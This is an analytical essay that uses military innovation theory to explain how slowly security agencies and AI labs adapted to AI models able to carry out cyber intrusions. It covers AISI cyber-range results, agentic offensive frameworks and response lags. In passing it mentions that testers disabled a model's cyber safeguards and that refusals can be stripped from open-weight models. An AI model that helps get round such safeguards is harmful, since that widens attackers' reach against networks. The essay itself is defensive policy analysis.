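# Why Security Institutions Adapt Slowly to AI-Enabled Threats: Explanations from Military Innovation Theory

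## The threat, the institutions and the theory

Military innovation studies is the branch of political science that studies why armed forces change the way they fight, and why they so often fail to. Most of its cases come from twentieth-century armies, navies and air forces. In 2026 the agencies and companies responsible for computer security faced a similar problem. AI models had become able to carry out much of a computer intrusion by themselves, and these organisations had to decide how much of their practice to change, and how quickly. Critics thought they were slow. Military innovation theory has several explanations for slowness in large security organisations, but its founders had generals and admirals in mind rather than civil servants or software companies.

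### What an AI-enabled cyber threat is

A cyberattack is AI-enabled when an AI model does part of the work that a skilled human attacker would otherwise do. That work includes finding software flaws, such as zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about), and writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to gain access. Carrying out a whole intrusion is harder, because an attacker who gets into one machine still has to look around, gain wider access and move through the network. Until recently, models helped with single steps and a person connected them, but the strongest models now connect the steps as well.

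Attackers usually do this with an agentic offensive framework rather than a chatbot alone. Such a framework connects a language model to hacking tools and automates one stage of an attack after another. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, describes these frameworks as software designed for red teaming, the practice of attacking a network with its owner's consent to find its weak points. According to the FBI, Artex, the best known of them, lets people with very little technical skill run complex operations against several targets at once.

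None of this is a new kind of attack. The NCSC judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which they pursue them. Officials in several countries repeated versions of this judgement throughout the year. It seems correct, but it makes the threat easy to underrate, because an organisation that faces familiar attacks in larger numbers can reasonably conclude that it needs to do more of what it already does.

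### The threat in 2026

The evidence comes from controlled tests of models and from the record of real attacks, and the two did not follow the same trend.

Much of the public testing comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of its expert-level tasks. A year later, one model succeeded at 73% of them, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

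That model was Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic held it back from general release and gave it to about fifty companies for defensive work. Krishnan (2026), in the opinion article *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days and could turn known flaws into working exploits 72.4% of the time, which Anthropic's earlier models rarely managed. He argued that the US government was not moving fast enough, and pointed out that software makers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. That figure is better evidence of the volume of work to come than of slowness, because makers ordinarily take weeks or months to issue a patch and the article appeared only nine days after the announcement.

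AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that its staff and outside experts build for practice attacks. The table gives the year's main results.

| Reported (2026) | Simulated network | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones: a small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
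| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower: a network with industrial equipment | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy: a hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Zero Energy is much harder. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted weak path. GPT-6.2 Astra nevertheless solved it in a median time of 15.4 hours and at a median cost of $168.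 Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his staff, whose job is to anticipate such results, had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The December result has limited implications for an ordinary company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three limitations: the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The April and May ranges had no active defenders either, so the tests measure what a model can do when nobody is trying to stop it.

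The safeguards are the limit most likely to wear away. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and strip out its refusals. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best of these models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI warned that the finding does not predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps of April. If they do, the developers' chosen customers will have had exclusive access to such a capability for less than a year.

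Other measurements also show improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for security risks, reports results from challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and at 39% of the hard ones, against 17%. Neither solved any at the highest level. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. It reports that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had then exceeded the trend. AISI stresses that the estimate depends on few models and few long tasks. Even so, an agency that plans by the year would have to plan for two or three doublings at a time.

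Real attacks lagged behind the tests. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months, not years. The first visible change was among defenders, as software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks as late as 22 September. When the NCSC launched its annual report on 3 November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) noted that experts had still not seen the exploitation of flaws rise in line with their discovery.

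Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as adding that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses. The statements of early and late November can both be true, since one concerns exploitation in general and the other concerns AI-assisted attacks. But together they suggest that the increase had been under way for about two months before the agency announced it.

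The American equivalent came on 30 November, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). The agency said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. Most of its recommendations are long-standing: taking systems off the public internet where possible, installing security updates promptly, requiring stronger logins, dividing networks into segments, and rehearsing the response to an incident. One of the few that respond specifically to AI is to watch for sudden bursts of activity at machine volume.

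In *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, Greig (2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many agencies attackers had reached. Greig lists recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, among others, but does not establish that AI tools played a part in each. Firms that respond to breaches told Reuters that they had seen between 30% and 100% more of them over the past month than in the previous year. The advisory is therefore firm evidence that these attacks reached US government networks, but poor evidence of their extent.

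The FBI, Microsoft and other technology companies had been warning about Artex and a similar tool, Cairn, for weeks before CISA published its alert. However, Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reported similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany at around the same time as CISA's. Whether a gap of some weeks counts as slow depends on which event it is measured from, and several events in 2026 could be the starting point.

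### The institutions and their duties

No single American institution is responsible for the whole problem. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water. It can use binding operational directives to order federal civilian agencies to act, and one in 2026 set rules for deciding which security updates to install first. It has no such general power over companies, which own about 85% of critical infrastructure by Krishnan's estimate, so it mainly offers them advice. Krishnan also noted in April that CISA was short of resources and still finalising the rules that would make operators report a breach within 72 hours.

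The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and data, and protects classified systems. Cyber Command, a military command, defends the Pentagon's networks and conducts cyber operations against foreign adversaries. The Pentagon set it up in 2010 under the officer who also ran the NSA. Both have defensive reasons to want a software flaw fixed, but unlike CISA, they also have offensive uses for it.

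The Treasury leads federal work with banks and other financial firms on their cybersecurity, and has itself disclosed a breach. The National Cyber Director, a post that Congress created in 2021, advises the president and coordinates cyber policy across the agencies, with a White House staff but no operational forces. The FBI investigates intrusions and issues its own warnings. Zurier (2026) reported in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that the FBI's director promoted a separate six-step programme for organisations the day after CISA's advisory. In July 2026 the government added Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws with AI.

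Britain assigns AI testing and advice to different bodies. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and describes its findings as a guide for government and for bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which then issue advice to businesses. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. AISI was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025, along with a narrower remit. It depends on the cooperation of the companies whose models it tests, and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

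AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, are the most unusual members of the group. The leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They have no public duty to defend anyone's network, but they make the capability in question, usually learn of it first, and decide who may use it. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI gave approved defenders a model with fewer restrictions (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). Krishnan points out that earlier offensive tools of comparable power came from inside state intelligence services, whereas Mythos Preview came out of a commercial product plan. Its developer briefed CISA and the Department of Commerce before the launch, on its own initiative.

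### Military innovation studies

Scholars of military change try to explain why armed forces sometimes change how they fight, even in peacetime, despite strong obstacles. An army has every reason to want the best way of fighting, since a bad one can lead to defeat. But its size makes any change expensive, and its hierarchy gives the power to decide to senior officers, who reached their rank by mastering the existing methods. Because wars are infrequent, an army can also keep an obsolete method for decades without any event that proves it obsolete. These conditions would lead one to expect that armed forces hardly ever change.

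The study of military innovation in its present form dates from 1984, when the political scientist Barry Posen published *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, a comparison of Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. Posen argued that doctrine, an organisation's settled view of its purpose and how it should operate, changes mainly when political leaders force it to. Earlier studies addressed similar questions, notably about American missile programmes, but their authors saw themselves as students of bureaucratic politics. Later scholars claimed this work for the new field.

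Adam Grissom's 2006 survey sorted the literature on military innovation into four schools. The civil-military school attributes change to political leaders outside the organisation, often helped by mavericks, insiders who challenge the mainstream with a new way of working. The interservice school attributes it to competition between services for missions and budgets. The intraservice school attributes it to senior officers within a single service who back a new branch and give its specialists a route to high rank. The cultural school explains both change and resistance to it by the beliefs members share about who they are and what their work is. Grissom acknowledged that each school is a simplification, because the scholars in it disagree among themselves.

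Two of his observations matter for the events of 2026. He found that scholars knew a good deal about change that begins with ministers and senior officers, and very little about change that begins in combat units. He also reported that scholars had rejected the idea that a dangerous enemy or a powerful new technology is enough by itself to bring about change. They came to treat threats and technologies as conditions that permit innovation but do not, on their own, explain any particular case. Anyone who expects the results from Zero Energy alone to produce reform is relying on the rejected idea.

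After Grissom's survey, Michael Horowitz offered a further explanation in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argued that whether a state adopts an innovation depends on its adoption capacity, meaning whether it has the money and organisational flexibility the innovation requires. This shifts attention from whether an organisation's leaders want to change to whether they can.

All of these explanations rest on evidence from armed forces, and they may not hold for CISA or OpenAI. They fit Cyber Command best, because it is a military organisation with ranks, services and a chain of command. They fit CISA less well. Its staff are civilians who can join or leave in mid-career, and its head is already a political appointee, so "civilian intervention" has to mean something other than politicians overruling generals. They fit AI labs least well, because the labs answer to investors and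 customers, and the oldest of the leading ones dates only from 2010.

The original puzzle rests on the premise that organizations go years without meeting an enemy, as armies do. That premise may not hold for network defenders, who face adversaries constantly. CISA's staff, for example, spent the autumn of 2026 responding to real intrusions. If such agencies still change slowly, a lack of testing cannot be the cause, and the explanation must lie in their politics, structure or resources.

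## What counts as innovation, and how slow is slow

A critic who calls an agency slow has to say which change was due and by when. Scholars of military innovation have never agreed on what counts as an innovation, and their definitions lead to different verdicts on the same cyber agency. The benchmark for speed matters just as much. The US government launched Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws, 98 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. That was 12 days later than the president's order allowed, but far faster than any navy adopted the aircraft carrier.

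### What scholars mean by innovation

The political scientist Stephen Rosen gave the most demanding definition in wide use. In 1988 he defined a major innovation as a change that forces one of a service's main combat arms, such as the infantry, to alter how it operates and how it relates to the other arms, and to give up or downgrade some of its traditional missions. Rosen expected a fight over such changes because some people inside the service would lose standing. *Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin, 2017) summarises Rosen's later argument that a service takes up "a new theory of victory", a new account of how it will win, once one side has won an ideological struggle inside the service and gathered wider support.

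For his 2006 survey, Grissom drew three criteria for innovation from the cases scholars had studied. The change must alter how units operate in the field, be significant in scope and effect, and make the force more effective. A reform of procurement or administration qualifies only if it leads to a change in the field. Grissom acknowledged that judging a change by its results is a questionable method. Oddly, a sweeping reform that leaves an army weaker can be an innovation by Rosen's definition but not by Grissom's criteria.

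Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck later surveyed dozens of studies and found that what one scholar called an innovation another might call an adaptation. They proposed treating innovation as a process with three stages. Invention produces the new idea or technology, incubation is the period in which an organisation tests and refines it, and implementation puts it into regular use. William Greenwalt, a former US defence official, instead proposed a taxonomy in 2025 that lists invention among the "enablers" of innovation, along with finance and the workforce. This disagreement affects when to start measuring how long an innovation takes. Innovation in AI-based cyber defence began years ago if invention is the starting point, but it may not have begun yet if the starting point is a change in field practice.

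Most scholars would agree that invention alone changes little. Britain's navy built the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, but the American and Japanese navies made carriers the centre of their fleets. It is harder to say whether buying a new weapon counts as innovation. Under Rosen's definition, a purchase alone is not evidence of innovation. But Theo Farrell, a scholar of culture and military change, defined innovation as a major change that an organisation institutionalises in new doctrine, a new structure or a new technology. Under that definition, a large enough purchase might qualify.

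Imitation can count as innovation. Griffin reports that Farrell and Terry Terriff included copying other professional armed forces among the sources of innovation, alongside senior leadership and external shock. This seems right for cyber defence. An agency that borrows an ally's method may have to reorganise as thoroughly as the ally did, and borrowing the idea does not make its networks less safe.

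Adaptation is a smaller change than innovation. Farrell defined it as a change to tactics, techniques or existing technologies that improves performance in operations. Adaptations can add up to an innovation, but Griffin reviews evidence that they often do not. Sergio Catignani found that good improvisation by British army units in Afghanistan could reduce the pressure on the institution to learn. Nina Kollars studied gun trucks, which American soldiers armed and armoured themselves to protect convoys, and found that informal networks of soldiers could solve a problem well without producing any permanent change. A cyber agency whose staff cope with many AI-assisted attacks through exceptional effort could likewise fail to make lasting changes.

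### Three cases from computer security

These definitions need some adapting to fit a civilian agency. In place of combat arms, CISA has branches with their own missions, such as responding to incidents and managing software flaws. Its equivalent of battlefield results would be the number of intrusions it prevents or contains. The table applies the definitions to three hypothetical agencies.

| What the agency does | Rosen | Grissom | Horowitz and Pindyck |
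|---|---|---|---|
| Buys an AI tool that sorts security alerts | Not an innovation | Only if analysts work differently and stop more intrusions | Incubation at most |
| Shortens its patching deadlines | Not an innovation | Possibly, if breaches fall sharply | No new idea to incubate |
| Reorganises around automated defence | An innovation, if older missions lose standing | Not until results improve | Implementation |

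The agency that buys the tool to help its analysts do the same job better has only made a purchase, and it could cancel the contract next year without changing anything else. If it bought the tool to learn what its analysts should stop doing, Horowitz and Pindyck's scheme would place it further along, but an outsider would struggle to tell which intention the agency had.

Shortening a patching deadline is usually adaptation, as with CISA's 2026 directive on which updates to install first. It becomes innovation at roughly the point where extra effort is no longer enough to meet the deadline. If a deadline falls from a month to a week, an agency can meet it by working harder or hiring. If it falls to a few hours, no human team can test every update in time, and the agency has to automate decisions about what to install.

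The reorganised agency lets automated systems isolate machines and shut down suspicious programs without human approval, while its analysts supervise and write the rules. This satisfies Rosen's definition, because the analysts who used to make those judgements one at a time lose much of their former role. Grissom's criteria are harder to apply, because a successful defence leaves little trace and an agency that gets better at detection will at first report more intrusions. Clear proof of effectiveness may take years to emerge.

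Gold Eagle is also hard to classify. As a new structure, it would count as innovation under Farrell's definition if the change were major enough. But it fails Rosen's test, because no agency had to give up a mission when the White House created it.

### Where the delay occurs

A response can stall at several points, and a single figure for its length doesn't show which one. The recognition lag runs from the appearance of a threat until the institution's leaders accept that their current methods are inadequate. The decision lag runs from then until a binding commitment, such as an order, a directive or a budget. The implementation lag runs from that commitment until the new practice is routine.

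Knowing which stage is slow helps in choosing between explanations. Slow recognition of a threat suggests that an organisation lacks information or has a culture that discounts it. A slow decision suggests a dispute about missions or money, or inattention from political leaders. An organisation that decides quickly but takes years to deliver probably lacks staff, funds or flexibility.

The date of recognition is the hardest to establish because recognition happens in private. For instance, the NCSC may have spent the two months before it announced the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks collecting evidence, or deciding what to say about evidence it already had. An official warning shows only that recognition had occurred by that date.

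The start of the lag is no easier to date. Critics tend to count from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, but some officials had reason to worry earlier. By February 2026 AISI had estimated that cyber task lengths were doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its November 2025 estimate. Counting from February instead would add at least five weeks to the lag. It would also be a little unfair to the Americans, because the estimate was internal to another country's government.

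### Three yardsticks for slowness

The simplest way to measure an institution's speed is against its own deadlines, which are public and which it has accepted. But whether an organisation meets a deadline depends on how ambitious the deadline was as well as how fast the organisation works. Some deadlines also cover much larger tasks than others, so the same government can look quick or very slow depending on which task a critic chooses. CISA's unfinished rules on breach reporting, for example, stem from a law that Congress passed in 2022.

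The pace of the threat is a more relevant measure than deadlines, because a defender who meets every deadline can still fall behind. Part of that pace is how long an advantage lasts. AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so a government that takes longer than that to respond to a new closed model risks finding that anyone can use an equivalent.

The third yardstick is past military change. Carrier aviation took about two decades to develop, and Gold Eagle's 98 days is a little over 1% of that. The comparison makes Gold Eagle look too fast, because it measures the launch of a new organisation against the full development of a way of fighting. The navy's equivalent of that launch would be its first experimental carrier.

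Wartime armies may be the better comparison, since *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines constant contact with adversaries as a feature of cyber conflict. The German army rebuilt its infantry tactics in about two years during the First World War. That pace would have been respectable for an army under fire, so it is a useful second case beside the 98 days.

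### Working out the lag

Fifty-six days passed between 7 April and 2 June 2026, when the president signed the executive order calling for the clearinghouse. This period covers both recognition and decision, but most of it was probably decision lag because Anthropic had briefed two agencies in advance. The order allowed 30 days to set up the clearinghouse. *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) dates the launch to 14 July, 42 days after the order.

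Suppose a threat's capability doubles every D months and an institution takes L months to respond. During that time the capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/D), so it doubles if the response takes one doubling time and quadruples if it takes two.

The best-known doubling time comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the 98 days (3.2 months) to Gold Eagle's launch contain about 0.9 doublings, so the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.9. A two-year lag contains 6.7 doublings, a factor of about 100.

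In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 131 days for models since 2023 and about 196 days for its whole record. For cyber tasks, AISI estimated 4.7 and 8 months, using a stricter standard of 80% success. The table shows the same calculation for each estimate.

| Tasks and date of estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 98 days | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 1.9 times | about 100 times |
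| Software, January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 1.7 times | about 48 times |
| Software, January 2026, whole record | 196 days | 1.4 times | about 13 times |
| Cyber, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 1.6 times | about 34 times |
| Cyber, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.3 times | 8 times |

On every estimate, the threat less than doubled before Gold Eagle's launch, so launching on day 98 instead of day 86, the date the order set, made very little difference by this measure. A two-year delay would matter much more, even on the slowest estimate. The formula weights long lags much more heavily than short ones, which suggests that critics of the twelve-day overrun were focused on the wrong part of the response.

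Implementation matters because launching the clearinghouse does not make it a working service. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not said which agency would run the clearinghouse from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Because its role is mainly to coordinate, the clearinghouse cannot order companies to fix flaws. Hsiao reports that analysts doubted its ability to get flaws fixed more than its ability to find them. If a working service had taken until early December, eight months after Mythos Preview, the factor would have been between 3 and 5 on the two most recent estimates.

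### What the sum leaves out

The factor of 1.9 refers to the length of tasks that models complete in tests, most of them software tasks rather than intrusions, and not to the damage attackers did. METR explained in a January 2026 note that a horizon of several hours means a model can replace that much human labour, usually in far less time. The individual horizons are also imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to more than 20.

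The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take over each task, which METR's method treats as known. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size matters little over a short lag. If the doubling time were 10% shorter or longer than 3.6 months, horizons would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.0 over 98 days, but by a factor of about 67 to about 170 over two years.

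Equal multiples in time horizon may not be equal gains in ability, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models are now past that range on software tasks, but on AISI's cyber tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only 16 minutes at 80% success. If cyber tasks behave like software tasks, some of the growth that AISI measured was within this easier range.

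AISI's tests may also err in the other direction, by understating what models can do. To keep its results comparable, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task, although it allows up to 100 million on its cyber ranges. Without the limit, the strongest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt. The 4.7-month figure covers only the period before that model, and AISI did not know whether the newer models marked a faster trend or a single jump.

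Some critics doubt that benchmark trends describe real work at all. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did. This is a serious objection to using the formula for AI research, but a weaker one for hacking, because an intrusion resembles a benchmark more closely than research does: the attacker knows at once whether it worked. Lohn makes a related point about the tight feedback loop between training an AI model and using it in cyberspace.

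Above all, the formula extends a past trend and is not a forecast. Applied to the two decades of carrier aviation, it would give 67 doublings at METR's rate, enough to make a one-hour task longer than the age of the universe. What models have already done is a better check because it needs no extrapolation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the progress from The Last Ones in April to Zero Energy in December as a rapid advance. Over those eight months the models' abilities changed in kind, at least against networks that nobody was defending.

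### Bureaucracy and the speed of defence

The calculation holds the defender's lag fixed while the threat grows. Lohn gives a reason to expect this, as one of nine arguments for an attacker advantage. Attackers are often small groups that answer to nobody, whereas defenders need approval to buy a tool, hire a specialist or wipe an infected machine. Even a change to a spam filter may need a manager's consent. An intruder can load an AI tool onto a classified network without the paperwork the network's owner would have to complete. When approvals limit how fast defenders can act, faster technology helps attackers more.

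Suppose a defender needs one day to analyse a flaw, ten days to get approval for the fix and one day to install it, while an attacker needs two days to write an exploit. If AI makes the technical work ten times faster, the attacker's time falls from two days to about five hours, but the defender's falls only from 12 days to 10.2, because approval still takes ten days.

In the same illustration, a defender that also removes the wait for approval cuts its time from 12 days to about five hours, a far larger gain than the attacker's. Lohn similarly argues that attackers have less to gain because they are already fast. In 2017, for example, they quickly turned EternalBlue, a leaked exploit, into the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. Defenders lose most of their time getting known fixes widely installed, and AI could shorten that. Officials can also redesign approvals by delegating tactical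 decisions to staff or software and by writing purchase contracts that cover all future releases of a product. AI could answer the technical questions that now hold up officials who lack the expertise to judge a new tool.

Neither argument settles how fast defenders will be in practice, because that depends on whether they are willing to delegate. Removing approvals on the scale of the illustration would mean reorganising around automated defence, which is an innovation by Rosen's definition. An agency willing only to adapt would still take ten days.

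An institution may have good reasons to keep some delays. Defenders have to keep their systems running, and a bad fix can do as much harm as an intrusion. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted businesses in many sectors. Lohn accepts that cutting bureaucracy brings technical and legal risks that an institution may refuse to take, and expects some of the delay to remain even with very advanced AI.

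## Civilian intervention: change forced by political leaders

An agency may keep an approval step even when dropping it would let the agency fix software flaws in hours. Barry Posen's explanation is that large organisations prefer arrangements they already know, so someone with authority over them has to force a change. For an armed force, that is usually the government of the day.

According to the theory of civilian intervention, armed forces want autonomy, resources and certainty, so they avoid innovation unless they suffer a defeat or somebody pushes them. Political leaders start to push when a foreign threat grows. Because few politicians know how to fight a war, they rely on mavericks inside the force.

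In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen drew these steps from organisation theory, which explains why armed forces fail to change, and balance-of-power theory, which explains why governments intervene. Balance-of-power theory treats states as reacting to changes in one another's strength. His department's summary of the book at MIT calls balance-of-power theory the more useful of the two, but Gallo (2018), in *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime*, reports that Posen slightly favoured organisation theory. The argument depends on both theories, and critics have disputed each of its steps.

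### What armed forces want

Posen explained the preference for certainty in his MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*. All large organisations work by routine and dislike uncertainty, but an armed force faces more of it than most because its task is to destroy another organisation that is trying to destroy it. It often depends on a few very valuable machines, as Japan's navy did when it lost four aircraft carriers in one day's fighting at Midway in 1942. Exercises are a poor guide to how it would fare in a real war. An agreed doctrine helps people to act together when communications fail, and Posen thought that an army on the brink of war might prefer a poor doctrine that everyone knew to having none.

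Officers also have a career interest in the size and wealth of their service. Unlike a doctor, who can choose patients and even move abroad, an officer has only one possible employer, the government. Posen allowed that officers' loyalty to their service could weaken as more of them did work that civilian firms would pay for. Cyber specialists do such work. An analyst who can leave CISA for a security company has less reason to defend the agency's budget, but also less reason to stay and reform it.

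In *Imagining War*, Kier (2017, first published in 1997) disputes the idea that all armed forces want the same things. She argues that each has its own organisational culture, which shapes how it responds to limits set by civilians. Her explanation of French doctrine differs from Posen's. Between the world wars, the French army adopted a slow, defensive way of fighting, often associated with the Maginot Line. Posen sees this as what an army chooses when politicians leave it alone. Kier instead starts from the politicians' decision in 1928 to cut military service to one year. French officers believed that conscripts with so little training could only defend, and she argues that officers with other beliefs would have seen other options.

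Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla (1999), in *Predicting Military Innovation*, a RAND study for the US Army, left out cultural explanations because they thought these had a weak record and little predictive power. That is a fair reason for a forecaster to omit them, but it does not rebut Kier's argument about France. Porch, in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, contends that the fault lay in France and Britain's failure to carry out their doctrines effectively, rather than in the doctrines themselves. If so, the defeat of 1940 is poor evidence that an army left alone chooses its doctrine badly, which is a problem for both Posen and Kier.

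On Posen's view, a president can expect a cyber agency to resist whatever reduces its independence, while on Kier's, the president would first have to know what the agency's staff believe about their work to predict its response. CISA, for example, deals with companies mainly by giving advice, and staff who regard companies' trust as their main asset might respond to almost any new instruction with more advice.

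### Why they wait for a push

Posen inferred from armed forces' wish for certainty that they rarely innovate by choice, because a new method is a gamble and peacetime offers little proof that it will work. According to Isaacson and colleagues, this pessimistic school expects change after a recent failure, when resources are spare, or when civilians compel it. They also record Stephen Rosen's objection that failure is neither necessary nor sufficient for change. Some armed forces have changed after victories, and others have changed little after defeats.

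Gallo's evidence is more damaging, because it comes from a country where civilian control is strong. He counted five changes of doctrine in the US Army between the end of the Second World War and September 2001, only one in wartime. Three redefined how the army meant to fight: the "pentomic" reorganisation of the 1950s for a nuclear battlefield, Active Defense in 1976, and AirLand Battle in the 1980s. Gallo concluded that civilian intervention was neither necessary nor sufficient for doctrinal innovation.

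Kimberly Zisk described one way militaries can change without pressure from political leaders. In her study of the Soviet Union between 1955 and 1991, officers watched their rivals' doctrine and reacted when a change threatened their own plans, which she called reactive innovation. When NATO adopted Flexible Response, a strategy of matching the level of an attack instead of going straight to nuclear weapons, the Soviet military began to rethink its own preparations without waiting for political leaders to insist.

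Gallo doubts that Zisk was always studying doctrine, because she also counted war plans and strategy, and political leaders help shape strategy anyway. Posen could also reply that officers who expect politicians to interfere may change early to keep control of the details. In later work he accepted that armed forces use doctrine to manage this risk. If officers do this, political pressure could be present even without an order. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender could explain almost any voluntary change as anticipation of interference.

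Network defenders have more reason to react unprompted than Soviet planners did, because they experience their rivals' new methods directly, as intrusions. CISA's November advisory on agentic offensive frameworks drew on incidents its own staff had responded to. But most of the advice was long-standing, so in that case direct experience of attacks led to adaptation at most.

### Why politicians push, and who helps them

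Posen argues that politicians defer to military officers while threats are low, but that fear leads them to override those officers when a rival grows stronger or defeat looks more likely.

British air defence is his best case. In the early 1930s, the Royal Air Force relied on bombers to deter enemies by threatening retaliation. As Germany rearmed, the government moved towards defence. The air force created Fighter Command in 1936, and in December 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence, pressed for fighters to take priority over bombers. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World’s First Integrated Air Defense System* calls the change of priority "a colossal shift". Radar stations detected incoming bombers, and a communications network passed the reports to controllers who sent up the fighters. The article credits Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command, and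 Henry Tizard, a chemist who advised the Air Ministry, with making this system work.

In Germany, Posen gave the same role to Hitler, who backed advocates of fast armoured warfare, such as the tank officer Heinz Guderian, against more cautious generals. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky makes the general point in *Military Innovation* (2005), an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture sheet, that the military resists innovation but contains suppressed ideas. Politicians therefore need only find the right insiders and overrule their superiors.

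Rosen rejected this reading of the British case in *Winning the Next War* (1991), arguing that air defence had grown largely inside the air force. London already had observers, fighter patrols and a central control room by the end of the First World War, and officers kept working on the problem in the years when ministers paid it little attention. *Contemporary American Military Innovation* (Haelig, 2017) summarises Rosen's wider view that senior officers bring about peacetime change with little direct input from civilian leaders.

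The two accounts seem to explain different parts of the same event. The air force supplied the method of control and some of the officers who believed in it, while ministers changed the order of priorities and probably sped up the work. Tizard's role complicates both accounts. Cortes, in a Hoover Institution paper on Britain's wartime scientists, argues that radar would have been impossible without the civilian academics on Tizard's committee, though he does not belittle Dowding's part. But because Tizard was a scientist and not a minister, his importance shows that an armed force may need outside expertise, which is a different claim from saying that it needs political leaders to force it to change.

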